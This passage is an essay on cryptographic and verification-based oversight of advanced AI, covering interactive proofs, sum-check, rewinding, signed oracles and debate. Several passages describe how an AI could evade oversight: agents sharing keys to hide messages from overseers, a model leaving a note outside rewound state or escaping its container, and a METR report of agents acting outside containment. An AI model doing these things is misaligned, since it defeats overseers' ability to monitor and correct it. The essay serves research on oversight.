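*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* quotes Szabo's claim that "if one-way functions exist", no computational entity, "classical or quantum", can crack symmetric cryptography that relies on them. This is nearly right, but it requires more than the condition he states.

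The entity must have limited computing power, because otherwise it could try every key. The function must also resist quantum computers, and resistance to ordinary computers doesn't guarantee this. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, so multiplication would not be one-way for anyone with such a machine. The definition also applies only to inputs that are "large enough", so it doesn't guarantee that 128 bits, or any other particular length, is sufficient.

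The cipher in use must also rely on a function that is actually one-way. Nobody has derived the security of AES from a simpler one-way function. People trust AES mainly because cryptographers have attacked it for more than two decades without breaking it. This is the same kind of evidence Dodgson had, though stronger.

Szabo added that public-key cryptography, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the key's owner can read it, would be equally safe if an "NP-hard" version existed. That condition is too weak, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases, and a randomly chosen key may not produce one. If all these conditions are met, his claim about ciphers holds against an agent of any intelligence. Dai objected to extending the claim to computers in general, which is a separate step.

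### Limits set by physics

Physics offers a limit that doesn't depend on unproved mathematics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ordinary counter overwrites at least one bit every time it moves to the next number. Counting through all 2²⁵⁶ values of a 256-bit key would therefore take at least

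1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

without testing a single key. Cooling the computer to 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, reduces this to about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, which is still the lifetime output of some 25 billion Suns.

The same calculation gives a much weaker limit for a 128-bit key. At room temperature the minimum energy is about 10¹⁸ joules, or roughly three days of the world's electricity. Real computers use far more than Landauer's minimum, but a much better engineer than us might get closer to it.

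A more serious caveat is that Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in steps that can each be undone, without erasing anything along the way. Such a machine could use arbitrarily little energy per step if it ran slowly enough. Counting is reversible, since adding 1 can be undone by subtracting 1. The figure of 25 billion Suns therefore applies only to computers that erase information as they count, not to every possible attacker, although nobody has built a reversible computer that could search for keys on anything like this scale.

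A quantum computer could search 2²⁵⁶ keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is one reason to prefer 256-bit keys to shorter ones. Physical limits on brute-force search don't constrain an attacker who has found a way to break the cipher without trying every key.

The speed of light gives a cleaner guarantee. Suppose a verifier sends a device an unpredictable question and receives the correct answer within two milliseconds. A signal can travel at most 600 kilometres in that time, so whatever answered is within 300 kilometres of the verifier. A more intelligent agent can't answer from farther away, although it can put a helper nearby.

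### What AI systems had broken by December 2026

AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography during 2026 and eliminated one candidate for a future standard, but there is no public evidence that they broke any standard algorithm in practical use.

That candidate was HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in HAWK's mathematics. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and that the person supervising it wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography. The model found a hidden symmetry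 that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that, for the smallest test version, the work of recovering a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

The same model made the best attack on a shortened version of AES, with seven of the usual ten rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because it requires about 2¹⁰⁵ texts chosen by the attacker and encrypted under the same unknown key (The Hacker News, 2026). Even at 10¹⁸ encryptions a second, the key's owner would need over a million years to encrypt them.

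In September, AI coding agents helped factor two numbers, of 862 and 896 bits, from a long-running RSA challenge. Birch points out that the work used no new mathematics, only an existing algorithm rewritten to run on many graphics chips. Factoring the larger number took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. RSA keys in normal use have 2,048 bits or more. Rumours in late November that an AI company had broken these too proved unfounded.

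On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to protect data from quantum computers. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions. Existing attacks are much faster but still infeasible.

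The attack matters because of how the work it requires grows. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by independent cryptographers, explains that scaling these standards up would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. If one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* (a formula that only illustrates the type), doubling *n* from 128 to 256 multiplies the first attacker's work by 3.4 × 10³⁸ and the second's by about 33,000. Defenders count on longer keys to keep ahead of a stronger attacker, but lengthening the key helps far less against the second kind of attack.

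Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the type of mathematics behind both standards, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that extra structure. A computer has checked the proofs, but the specification problem arises here too, because when Anthropic published them only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers' claims.

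Two days later, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and that it was unclear whether they meant Anthropic's work. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But someone who had broken an encryption system might well keep it secret. Birch recalls that in 1917 British intelligence disguised how it had obtained the Zimmermann telegram so that Germany would keep using the code.

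Encryption also has to resist future attackers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes adversaries who collect encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. If a file must stay secret for thirty years, its encryption has to hold against the most intelligent agent anyone builds in that time.

### Sound mathematics in a flawed system

An attacker doesn't have to break a cipher if the program around it has a mistake. Claude Mythos Preview found many flaws in the code of major cryptographic libraries before it found flaws in algorithms. Birch reports that AISLE, a startup that uses AI to look for bugs, found all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL's developers fixed in their January 2026 release. Some had been there since 1998, so they were already in the code when Dai complained about OpenSSL in 2012. Machine-checked proofs can rule out some mistakes of this kind.

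Mistakes also occur in the design, between the mathematical assumption and the code. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for errors in published cryptographic designs and found eight that fail at their stated settings or fall short of their claims. One was a commitment scheme, which should fix a message so that the sender can't change it before revealing it, but this one let the sender reveal any message. In another, two different messages of the same length produced the same digital fingerprint. Each failure was in the design built on a hard mathematical problem, and none made the problem itself easier to solve.

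The environments that hold AI systems are much larger and messier than a cipher. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had acted outside the environment meant to contain them.

### The RAND hypothesis and its critics

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater hypothesise that people could build practical safeguards against a superintelligent agent by starting from limits that apply to any agent. The report divides a secure system into four parts: primitives, protocols, practices and a threat model. Primitives are the building blocks, which rely on mathematics or physics. Protocols are the rules for combining them, and practices are what people have to do to keep the protocols working.

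Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the idea with Alice, Bob and an AI adversary called AIvan, who wants to intercept a message. At first AIvan can find stored keys, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. As he becomes more capable, they add Faraday shielding, which blocks radio signals, and then encryption that resists quantum computers. When AIvan can invent new physics, they use a one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think this approach could "deny, delay, and expose" an attack, giving people time to notice and respond, but they don't claim that it makes anyone invulnerable.

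Critics reply that many of these safeguards already fail against human attackers. The Stuxnet program, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, reached computers that had no internet connection. Shielding and encryption don't help if somebody talks an employee into opening the door or giving up the key. Limiting how much data can leave a building may not help either, since an attacker may need to send very little. Defences that need repeated testing and revision take years to get right, which may be too slow if AI improves quickly.

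The critics are right about practices, but their examples don't show that the primitives failed. People carried Stuxnet across the air gap on removable drives, so no signal had to cross it. Parts of Stuxnet also had valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so nobody had to forge a signature or guess a key. This gives some support to the hypothesis that hard limits hold against any attacker, but it also shows why such limits protect so little by themselves. A more intelligent agent has even less reason to attack the mathematics if the people and programs around it are easier targets.

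Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest dividing authority among several people, for instance by secret sharing, so that an agent has to win over all of them, any of whom might report it. If the agent has a one in ten chance of persuading each of three people, and they decide independently, it has a one in a thousand chance of persuading all three. Their decisions may not be independent, however, because a lie that fools one of them may fool the others for the same reason.

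Delay helps if someone will notice the attack and can stop it, as with a slow attempt to take over a power station. It helps much less if the attacker has already copied an encrypted file, because he can keep trying to decrypt it unobserved for as long as he likes.

### What a key decides

Cryptography can control who reads a message, who signs a document and who authorises an action. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies and gives it a signing key that the bank will accept for payments of up to $1,000. If the signature scheme is sound and the bank's software works, the agent can't authorise a larger payment, however intelligent it is.

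Cryptography can limit what an agent is permitted to do, but it can't stop the agent from using that permission badly. A company's purchasing agent can stay within its spending limit and still spend $1,000 on worthless goods twenty times a month, with a valid signature each time. Lowering the limit would make the agent less useful, and requiring a manager to sign as well only helps if the manager can tell a good purchase from a bad one.

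Encryption also protects whoever has the key, and that may be the agent. Two AI systems that share a key can exchange messages that their overseer can't read. The overseer can forbid such messages, but it may not be able to detect them, as the cat pictures showed.

If the agent signs its answer, the overseer can be sure who gave it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature is equally valid on a wrong answer, so the overseer needs another way to check whether the answer is right.

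## Checking answers the verifier could not have found

An overseer can check some answers that it could not have found. Cole's factors took a long search, but anybody who can multiply can confirm them. Much of the hope for overseeing advanced AI rests on the idea that most tasks are like this one, or that people can make them so.

### When checking is easier than producing

Problems in NP fit the idea by definition. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking an NP certificate to reading a proof in a book, with no chance to ask questions about it.

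Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it, and gave this as a reason for optimism about alignment. If he is right, people can supervise systems that do things people couldn't do themselves. The claim fits a lot of ordinary life, since people who couldn't build a telephone can usually tell which of two telephones works better.

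John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the claim does not hold in general. Problems in NP are easy to check by definition, so they are weak evidence about other problems. He gave an example where checking is harder than producing an answer. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

Each is right about some tasks. Leike's claim holds for a factorisation, a finished Sudoku, and products whose faults are quick and easy to find. It fails for the grandmaster's chess move and the cat picture with no hidden message, because those answers contain nothing the overseer could test.

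Wentworth's example also suggests a solution. The overseer can accept only programs in which every loop has a fixed limit, which it can confirm by reading the code. An honest programmer can easily comply. The overseer will reject some programs that would have stopped, but it will never accept one that runs forever. So an answer written to be checked can be easy to check even when checking an arbitrary answer is impossible. The dispute becomes how many claims a prover can put into a checkable form. These are the claims in NP if the verifier can only read what the prover writes, and probably far more if it can also ask questions.

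### Questions the prover cannot predict

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend always knows if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, and is almost certain to guess wrong at least once in twenty rounds.

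The man still can't see the difference, but he has excellent evidence that there is one. If the balls are the same colour, a more intelligent friend does no better than a stupid one, because the right answer depends on a coin toss that the friend didn't see. (This assumes that the friend can't peek, and that the balls have no scratches to tell them apart.)

Few claims come with such a convenient test. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how to create one for any claim about the sum of a polynomial's values, and many other claims can be rewritten in that form.

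### A sum checked in three rounds

Their method is the sum-check protocol. Justin Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* illustrates it with the polynomial

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = 2*x*₁³ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃

The prover correctly claims that the values of *g* add up to 12 over the eight ways of setting its three variables to 0 or 1. The first term contributes 2 in each of the four cases where *x*₁ is 1, and the other two terms each contribute 1 in two cases, so the total is 8 + 2 + 2 = 12.

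Both parties calculate with remainders after division by a prime *p*, which must be larger than any sum the prover might claim. Here *p* is 101, so the remainders run from 0 to 100. Mathematicians call this set a field of size 101.

In round one, the prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the other two and sends the result:

*g*₁(*X*) = 8*X*³ + 2*X* + 1

The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = 1 + 11 = 12, which agrees with the claim. But a dishonest prover could invent a polynomial that agrees with a false claim, so the verifier picks a random number, say 3, and computes *g*₁(3) = 223, which leaves a remainder of 21. The prover now has to show that the sum is 21 when *x*₁ is fixed at 3.

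In round two, the prover leaves the second variable open and sends *g*₂(*X*) = *X* + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 11 = 21, picks another random number, say 20, and gets *g*₂(20) = 30.

In round three, the prover sends *g*₃(*X*) = 23*X* + 54. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 54 + 77 = 131, which is 30 modulo 101, as required. The verifier picks 7 and computes *g*₃(7) = 215, which is 13 modulo 101.

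For the last step the verifier doesn't need the prover. It puts its three random numbers into the original polynomial and finds

*g*(3, 20, 7) = 54 + 21 + 140 = 215

This also leaves 13, so the verifier accepts.

Adding eight values directly would have been easier. But with a hundred variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ values to add (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), while the protocol takes a hundred short messages and still only one evaluation of *g*.

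### Why greater ability does not help a liar

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. The values of the true *g*₁ at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 8*X*³ + 3*X* + 1. This passes the check, because 1 + 12 = 13. But at 3, the verifier's random choice, it gives 24 instead of the true 21, so the prover now has to defend a second false claim. It sends the line 4*X* + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24. At the next random choice, 20, this gives 90 instead of the true 30. In the third round the prover sends 83*X* + 54, which again passes, and at 7 leaves a remainder of 29. The verifier evaluates *g* and gets 13 instead of 29, so it rejects.

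The prover escapes only if one of its false polynomials equals the true one at the point the verifier picks. From then on the remaining claim is true, and the prover can finish honestly. A better liar than this one would choose a first polynomial that agrees with the true *g*₁ at as many points as possible. It could match at most three, because the difference between two distinct polynomials of degree 3 is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3, which has at most three zeros. In the second and third rounds the polynomials are straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once. The verifier rejects any polynomial whose degree is too high, a rule that *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) includes in its full statement of the protocol.

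The chance that the liar survives is therefore at most

3/*p* + 1/*p* + 1/*p* = 5/*p*

That is about 5% when *p* is 101. With *p* = 2¹²⁷ − 1, a prime of 39 digits, it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) gives the general bound *Nd*/*p* for *N* variables of degree at most *d*. That bound is 9/*p* here, and using each variable's own degree instead of *d* lowers it to 5/*p*.

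The calculation contains no term for the prover's ability. The prover may know everything about *g*, have unlimited computing power and choose the best possible lie in every round, but it can't make a cubic with four zeros. It also has to send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. If it could predict 3, 20 and 7, it could get any false sum accepted, so a very capable agent would do better to attack the verifier's random number generator than the algebra. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the protocol's security properties in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically. An error in the argument is therefore unlikely, although somebody could still make one when programming the verifier.

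### From sums to games

Adding up polynomials is useful mainly because other questions reduce to it. Questions in logic do so easily. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). A logical formula turns into a polynomial that is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum over all settings of the variables counts how many of them make the formula true. A tutorial by Semiotic lists other uses, such as counting the triangles in a network and multiplying matrices.

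A sum of zero means that no setting works. A prover can show that a solution exists by producing one, but nobody knows a short certificate that none exists. The prover can still establish this by answering the verifier's questions. The trouble with the cat pictures was partly the same difficulty of showing that something is absent.

Games need one more idea, because a claim that White can win alternates between "there is a move" and "for every reply". In a game where each player always has two options, "for every reply" becomes a product of two values and "there is a move" becomes an "or". Each of these steps can double the polynomial's degree, so after a hundred turns the prover's messages would be far too long to read. Adi Shamir found a way to keep the degree small, and in doing so he proved one of the best-known results in complexity theory:

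IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of questions with an interactive proof, in which the verifier runs in polynomial time and the prover has unlimited computing power. IP equals PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. So with a prover's help, the verifier can check the answer to any question in PSPACE, even if settling it would take a computer with that much memory longer than the age of the universe. No interactive proof with one prover can go beyond PSPACE, because such a computer could go through all possible conversations one at a time and work out how well the best prover would do.

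Sum-check is a counterexample to the claim that an overseer must be as intelligent as what it oversees. The argument for that claim assumed that a check covers only what its designer anticipated or what the overseer can evaluate. Sum-check covers every message a prover could send, even though the verifier evaluates almost nothing. This assumes P and PSPACE differ, since otherwise the verifier could answer all these questions unaided.

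### What an honest prover has to compute

Completeness can require a great deal of computation from the prover, although soundness requires none. To convince the verifier that a chess move wins, an honest prover has to compute polynomials that sum over the whole tree of possible games, which no machine can do. Chess programs find strong moves by searching a tiny part of the tree and judging the rest by experience, and this doesn't help them compute the polynomials. A program may be right that a move wins, and far better than any human at finding such moves, and still be unable to prove it.

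Arbital's example of a string made with a one-way function shows the same problem. If people can write the function as a program, an agent could in theory prove that no input beginning with 111 produces its string. But as far as anybody knows, this would take about as much work as trying every such input. With a 256-bit input, that is about 2²⁵³ attempts, which is infeasible for the same reasons that encryption is safe.

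In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to avoid this problem for computations that the prover can carry out. In a doubly efficient interactive proof, the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. The protocol represents the computation as a circuit, which consists of simple logical operations arranged in layers with the input at the bottom. The prover makes a claim about the top layer. Each value there depends on values in the layer below, so the prover and verifier can use sum-check to turn the claim into one about that lower layer, at a point the verifier picks at random. They repeat this until the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has, so it can check that claim itself.

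For a circuit with *n* input bits and *S* operations in *D* layers, the verifier's work grows roughly as *n* + *D*, apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of *S*. For a computation with a trillion operations in a thousand layers, the verifier's work depends much more on the number of layers than on the number of operations. The verifier saves much less work when the steps have to happen one after another, because then there are nearly as many layers as operations. The circuit must also have a short description, or reading it would use up the time the verifier saves. As in an ordinary interactive proof, a dishonest prover gains nothing from having more computing power than the honest one.

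Some ways of shortening proofs give up that guarantee. ZKProof (2020) points out that sum-check doesn't make the proof of an NP statement much shorter than the certificate, and that there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can. Adding cryptographic commitments makes very short proofs possible, but a prover that can break the cryptography can then convince the verifier of false statements.

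### Models that prove their own answers

The protocol still needs a prover that can play its part, and Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their opening example is a student named Bob, who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he can infer little from that about this particular answer. If the model could also prove its answer to a trustworthy program, he wouldn't need to rely on its average score.

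For every question and every possible prover, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, the soundness error. The model's guarantee holds only on average. A model is "β-Self-Proving" if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on questions drawn from a stated distribution. It then answers correctly at least β − *s* of the time, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most *s* of the time. When the model fails to prove an answer, Bob goes without one but is not misled.

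Amit and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of conversations in which the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model holds its own conversations with the verifier and receives a reward when the verifier accepts.

Paper Notes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports a test of this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model that answers 53 for 212 and 159 can prove its answer by adding that 53 = 1 × 212 − 1 × 159. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 1 × 212 − 1 × 159, which is 53, so it can't be larger than 53. The best version of the model, which learned from annotated transcripts, convinced the verifier 96% of the time.

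This shows that a small neural network can learn to give answers with proofs, but it doesn't test a weak verifier against a strong prover. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, so this verifier could have found every answer itself. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that such work relies on handwritten verifiers. These provide the worst-case guarantee, but they also limit the method to questions for which somebody can write a sound verifier. Amit and colleagues report that the training method has spread widely since 2024 under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", including to medical reasoning and robotics. In those fields, the guarantee holds only if the program that gives the reward is sound.

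### Why human judgement blocks the algebra

All these proofs begin with a computation that somebody has written down in full, but many of the tasks people want to oversee include a step that nobody can write down, such as a lawyer deciding whether a clause is fair. Computer scientists model that step as an oracle, a source of answers that both parties can query but cannot inspect or write as a formula.

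In the last step of sum-check, the verifier has to evaluate *g* at a random point such as (3, 20, 7). This works when *g* is a formula, because a formula has a value there even though the original question only concerned zeros and ones. The step fails when *g* is an oracle, such as a lawyer who says yes or no to a clause. If the bits encoding the clause are replaced with 3, 20 and 7, she has nothing to read, and there is no formula for computing her answer.

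A result "relativises" if it remains true whatever oracle both parties can consult, which IP = PSPACE does not. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has claimed that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This seems too strong, since many useful claims about software involve no human judgement, but it is right about the tasks that worry people most.

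Nothing can fully repair this for oracles in general, because some oracle computations have no efficient interactive proof, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025. Suppose a computation asks a million unrelated yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. One false answer reverses the result. A verifier that checks a thousand of the answers has a one in a thousand chance of finding the false one, and the answers have no algebraic relation that would expose it. Debate avoids the problem by adding a second prover, who can point to the false answer but must be willing to. Three papers from 2026 study ways to use only one prover.

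### Spot checks on a robust computation

*How to Avoid Debate* assumes the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover defending a wrong output therefore has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so a random sample will probably include a falsified one.

The prover first writes out every question and answer and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, which prevents it from changing any entry later. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed output if those answers are right. This proof doesn't involve the oracle, so ordinary methods work. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions directly. If ε is 1%, it asks 200 questions. A list with more than 1% false answers passes with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and asking 2,750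 questions reduces this to about one in a trillion. These numbers don't depend on how many questions the computation asks.

The fingerprint relies on cryptography, so this version is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Two other versions withstand unlimited provers but require more work from the verifier. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover in these two versions must commit to checksums of all its answers at the start, because it could otherwise alter earlier answers slightly to its advantage. A fourth protocol replaces the robustness assumption with the assumption that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs only one query, at a random point, and the protocol relies on the hardness of a lattice problem. A database can be put into this form, but there is no known way to do the same for a lawyer's answers.

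*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers wouldn't mean much. But its opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, is not robust. If the contract has 10,000 passages and one is harmful, a single false answer turns a rejection into an approval. So ε has to be below 1/10,000, and the verifier would have to check more than 20,000 answers, which is more work than reading all 10,000 passages.

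The paper's suggestion of adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority, doesn't help here. If a hundred people judge each passage, the prover has to falsify about 50 answers out of a million, or one in 20,000, so the verifier now needs about 40,000 checks. Robustness suits questions about a document's general quality much better than a search for one bad clause, and an agent that wanted to do harm would need only one. The paper leaves open which realistic tasks are robust.

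### Questioning a prover that forgets

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that people who run an AI model can save its state, ask a question, and restore the saved state before asking the next one. The model then has no memory of its earlier answers, so it can't adjust later ones to fit them the way a suspect under questioning tries to.

The model never sees the verifier's other questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them, and they are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. Rewinding therefore replaces the cryptographic fingerprint. For robust computations, Guan and colleagues prove that a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most one third, however much computing power it has, and repetition can make this probability arbitrarily small. After the verifier has read the circuit once, its work depends on the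 length of the input and output and on 1/ε, but hardly on the size of the computation. They want to avoid cryptography partly because AI systems have produced results, still under review, that would give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

The protocol was tested on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small program that guesses a digit from six of its bright pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation queried it on up to 67 million different sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. At every size, the verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 queries across the images to bring the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. For the largest computation, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation would have, while the prover took about 60 times as long. In a separate test on a computation without an oracle,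 the prover ran about twice as fast as that of a leading cryptographic proof system.

The digit experiment is a weak test, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They chose 50 images for which the vote was robust. The verifier could also have estimated the majority without a prover, by sampling about as many sets of pixels itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, which these experiments didn't try.

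Rewinding also requires the verifier to control everything the prover can remember. If a cheating model can write a note somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, the guarantee fails. The proof holds against unlimited computing power, but only if the model can't get a message out of its container, and a more intelligent agent may well be better at finding a way to do so.

### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether a prover can convince a verifier without revealing confidential data. Suppose an AI system has designed a drug whose molecular structure is a trade secret, and a possible partner wants to know that the molecule passes a series of laboratory tests. From a zero-knowledge proof, the partner would learn that a molecule passing the tests exists and nothing more.

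They prove that this is impossible in general, even if the verifier can work for as long as the original computation did. Suppose a table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, filled in at random, with a zero for each test passed. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros. In one table, exactly one row does. A second table is identical except that this row is ordinary, so the claim is false. A cheating prover with the second table can send exactly the messages an honest prover would send with the first. The verifier can notice the difference only by looking at that row, and to do that it has to know which molecule the row belongs to. So a verifier that doesn't learn which molecule it is can't tell the true claim from the false one. Adding a second prover to debate the first doesn't help.

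The solution is to change the oracle by having the laboratory sign each result. The prover can then show that it holds a complete set of results with valid signatures and that they support its claim. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the proof no longer involves an oracle and standard zero-knowledge methods apply. The verifier does little work and doesn't need to query the laboratory, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. Chiesa and colleagues therefore present signatures as a way to oversee AI systems even when nothing is secret.

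They instead assume a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the key safe. This suits a laboratory or a database better than a busy expert, because the prover needs a real signature for every question in the computation. If 10,000 of those questions are for a physician, she has to answer all of them, so the protocol saves the verifier's time but not hers. And if the material in front of her is misleading, she will sign a mistake.

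### Procedures nobody can write down

All three papers treat the oracle as a fixed function that gives the same answer to the same question, whatever came before, and whose answers are correct by definition. But people get tired, and they change their minds after hearing a good argument or a bad but persuasive one. If a harmful passage in a contract persuades lawyers that it is harmless, a sound protocol will confirm that the lawyers approve of it.

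The same difficulty arises when a person is the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for people questioning a language model assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds. But a reviewer who misses a flaw because she doesn't know the relevant chemistry will miss it in every round.

In all these protocols, the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the power to carry it out. *How to Avoid Debate* ends with a harder problem, in which the verifier may have no such description. If an agent designs a better battery, for example, its overseers may not know how to design one themselves, but they may still be able to follow an argument about whether the design is safe.

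## Debate between two systems stronger than the judge

People who ask an agent to design a better battery may be unable to tell whether the design is safe, but a second agent of equal ability might be able to tell them. They may not have to trust the second agent, which can be no more honest than the first as long as it gains by exposing the first agent's mistakes and loses by inventing them. Courts use the same arrangement when a jury that knows no chemistry hears two chemists, each working for one side and looking for errors in the other's testimony.

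Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game for training AI systems. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both agents may give the same answer, so the rules never force either to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether that is true in a particular setting.

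### Halving a disputed sum

Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 prime numbers below 64. This is a claim about a sum of 64 terms, in which each prime counts as 1 and every other number as 0. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't want to test all 64. So he asks Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and checks that they add up to 19. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. Bob, who wants Alice to lose, says which count is wrong, and she has to split that count in the same way.

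| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 primes from 0 to 63 | 11 from 0 to 31, 8 from 32 to 63 | 32 to 63 |
| 8 from 32 to 63 | 4 from 32 to 47, 4 from 48 to 63 | 48 to 63 |
| 4 from 48 to 63 | 2 from 48 to 55, 2 from 56 to 63 | 48 to 55 |
| 2 from 48 to 55 | 1 from 48 to 51, 1 from 52 to 55 | 48 to 51 |
| 1 from 48 to 51 | 1 from 48 to 49, 0 from 50 to 51 | 48 to 49 |
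| 1 from 48 to 49 | 48 is not prime, 49 is prime | 49 |

The judge sees that 49 is 7 × 7 and rules against Alice. He has done six additions and tested one number. If Alice had given the correct count, 18, and split it correctly each time, Bob could not have won, because her count for whichever half he disputed would have been right, and the judge would have confirmed this when he tested the last number.

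Unlike sum-check, this doesn't require a formula, because the judge only looks at an ordinary term of the sum. The term can be anything he can decide, including whether a clause in a contract is fair, so the oracle obstacle doesn't arise. But the judge needs Bob to know which half is false and be willing to say so.

The chess beginner can use debate too, by asking a second grandmaster to play against the recommended move. He only has to check that the moves are legal and see who wins. A single game follows one of millions of possible lines of play. If both sides play well, it is still good evidence about the others, because a player with a better reply would have used it.

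Irving and colleagues also give an everyday example. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of his verdict after any of these statements, so the debate stops only when one agent doesn't expect to change the judge's mind again. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob has already shown that her first answer wasn't the best. This rule is harsh by the standards of human conversation, but it keeps debates short because an agent has to refute only one thing its opponent said.

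### What a weak judge can decide

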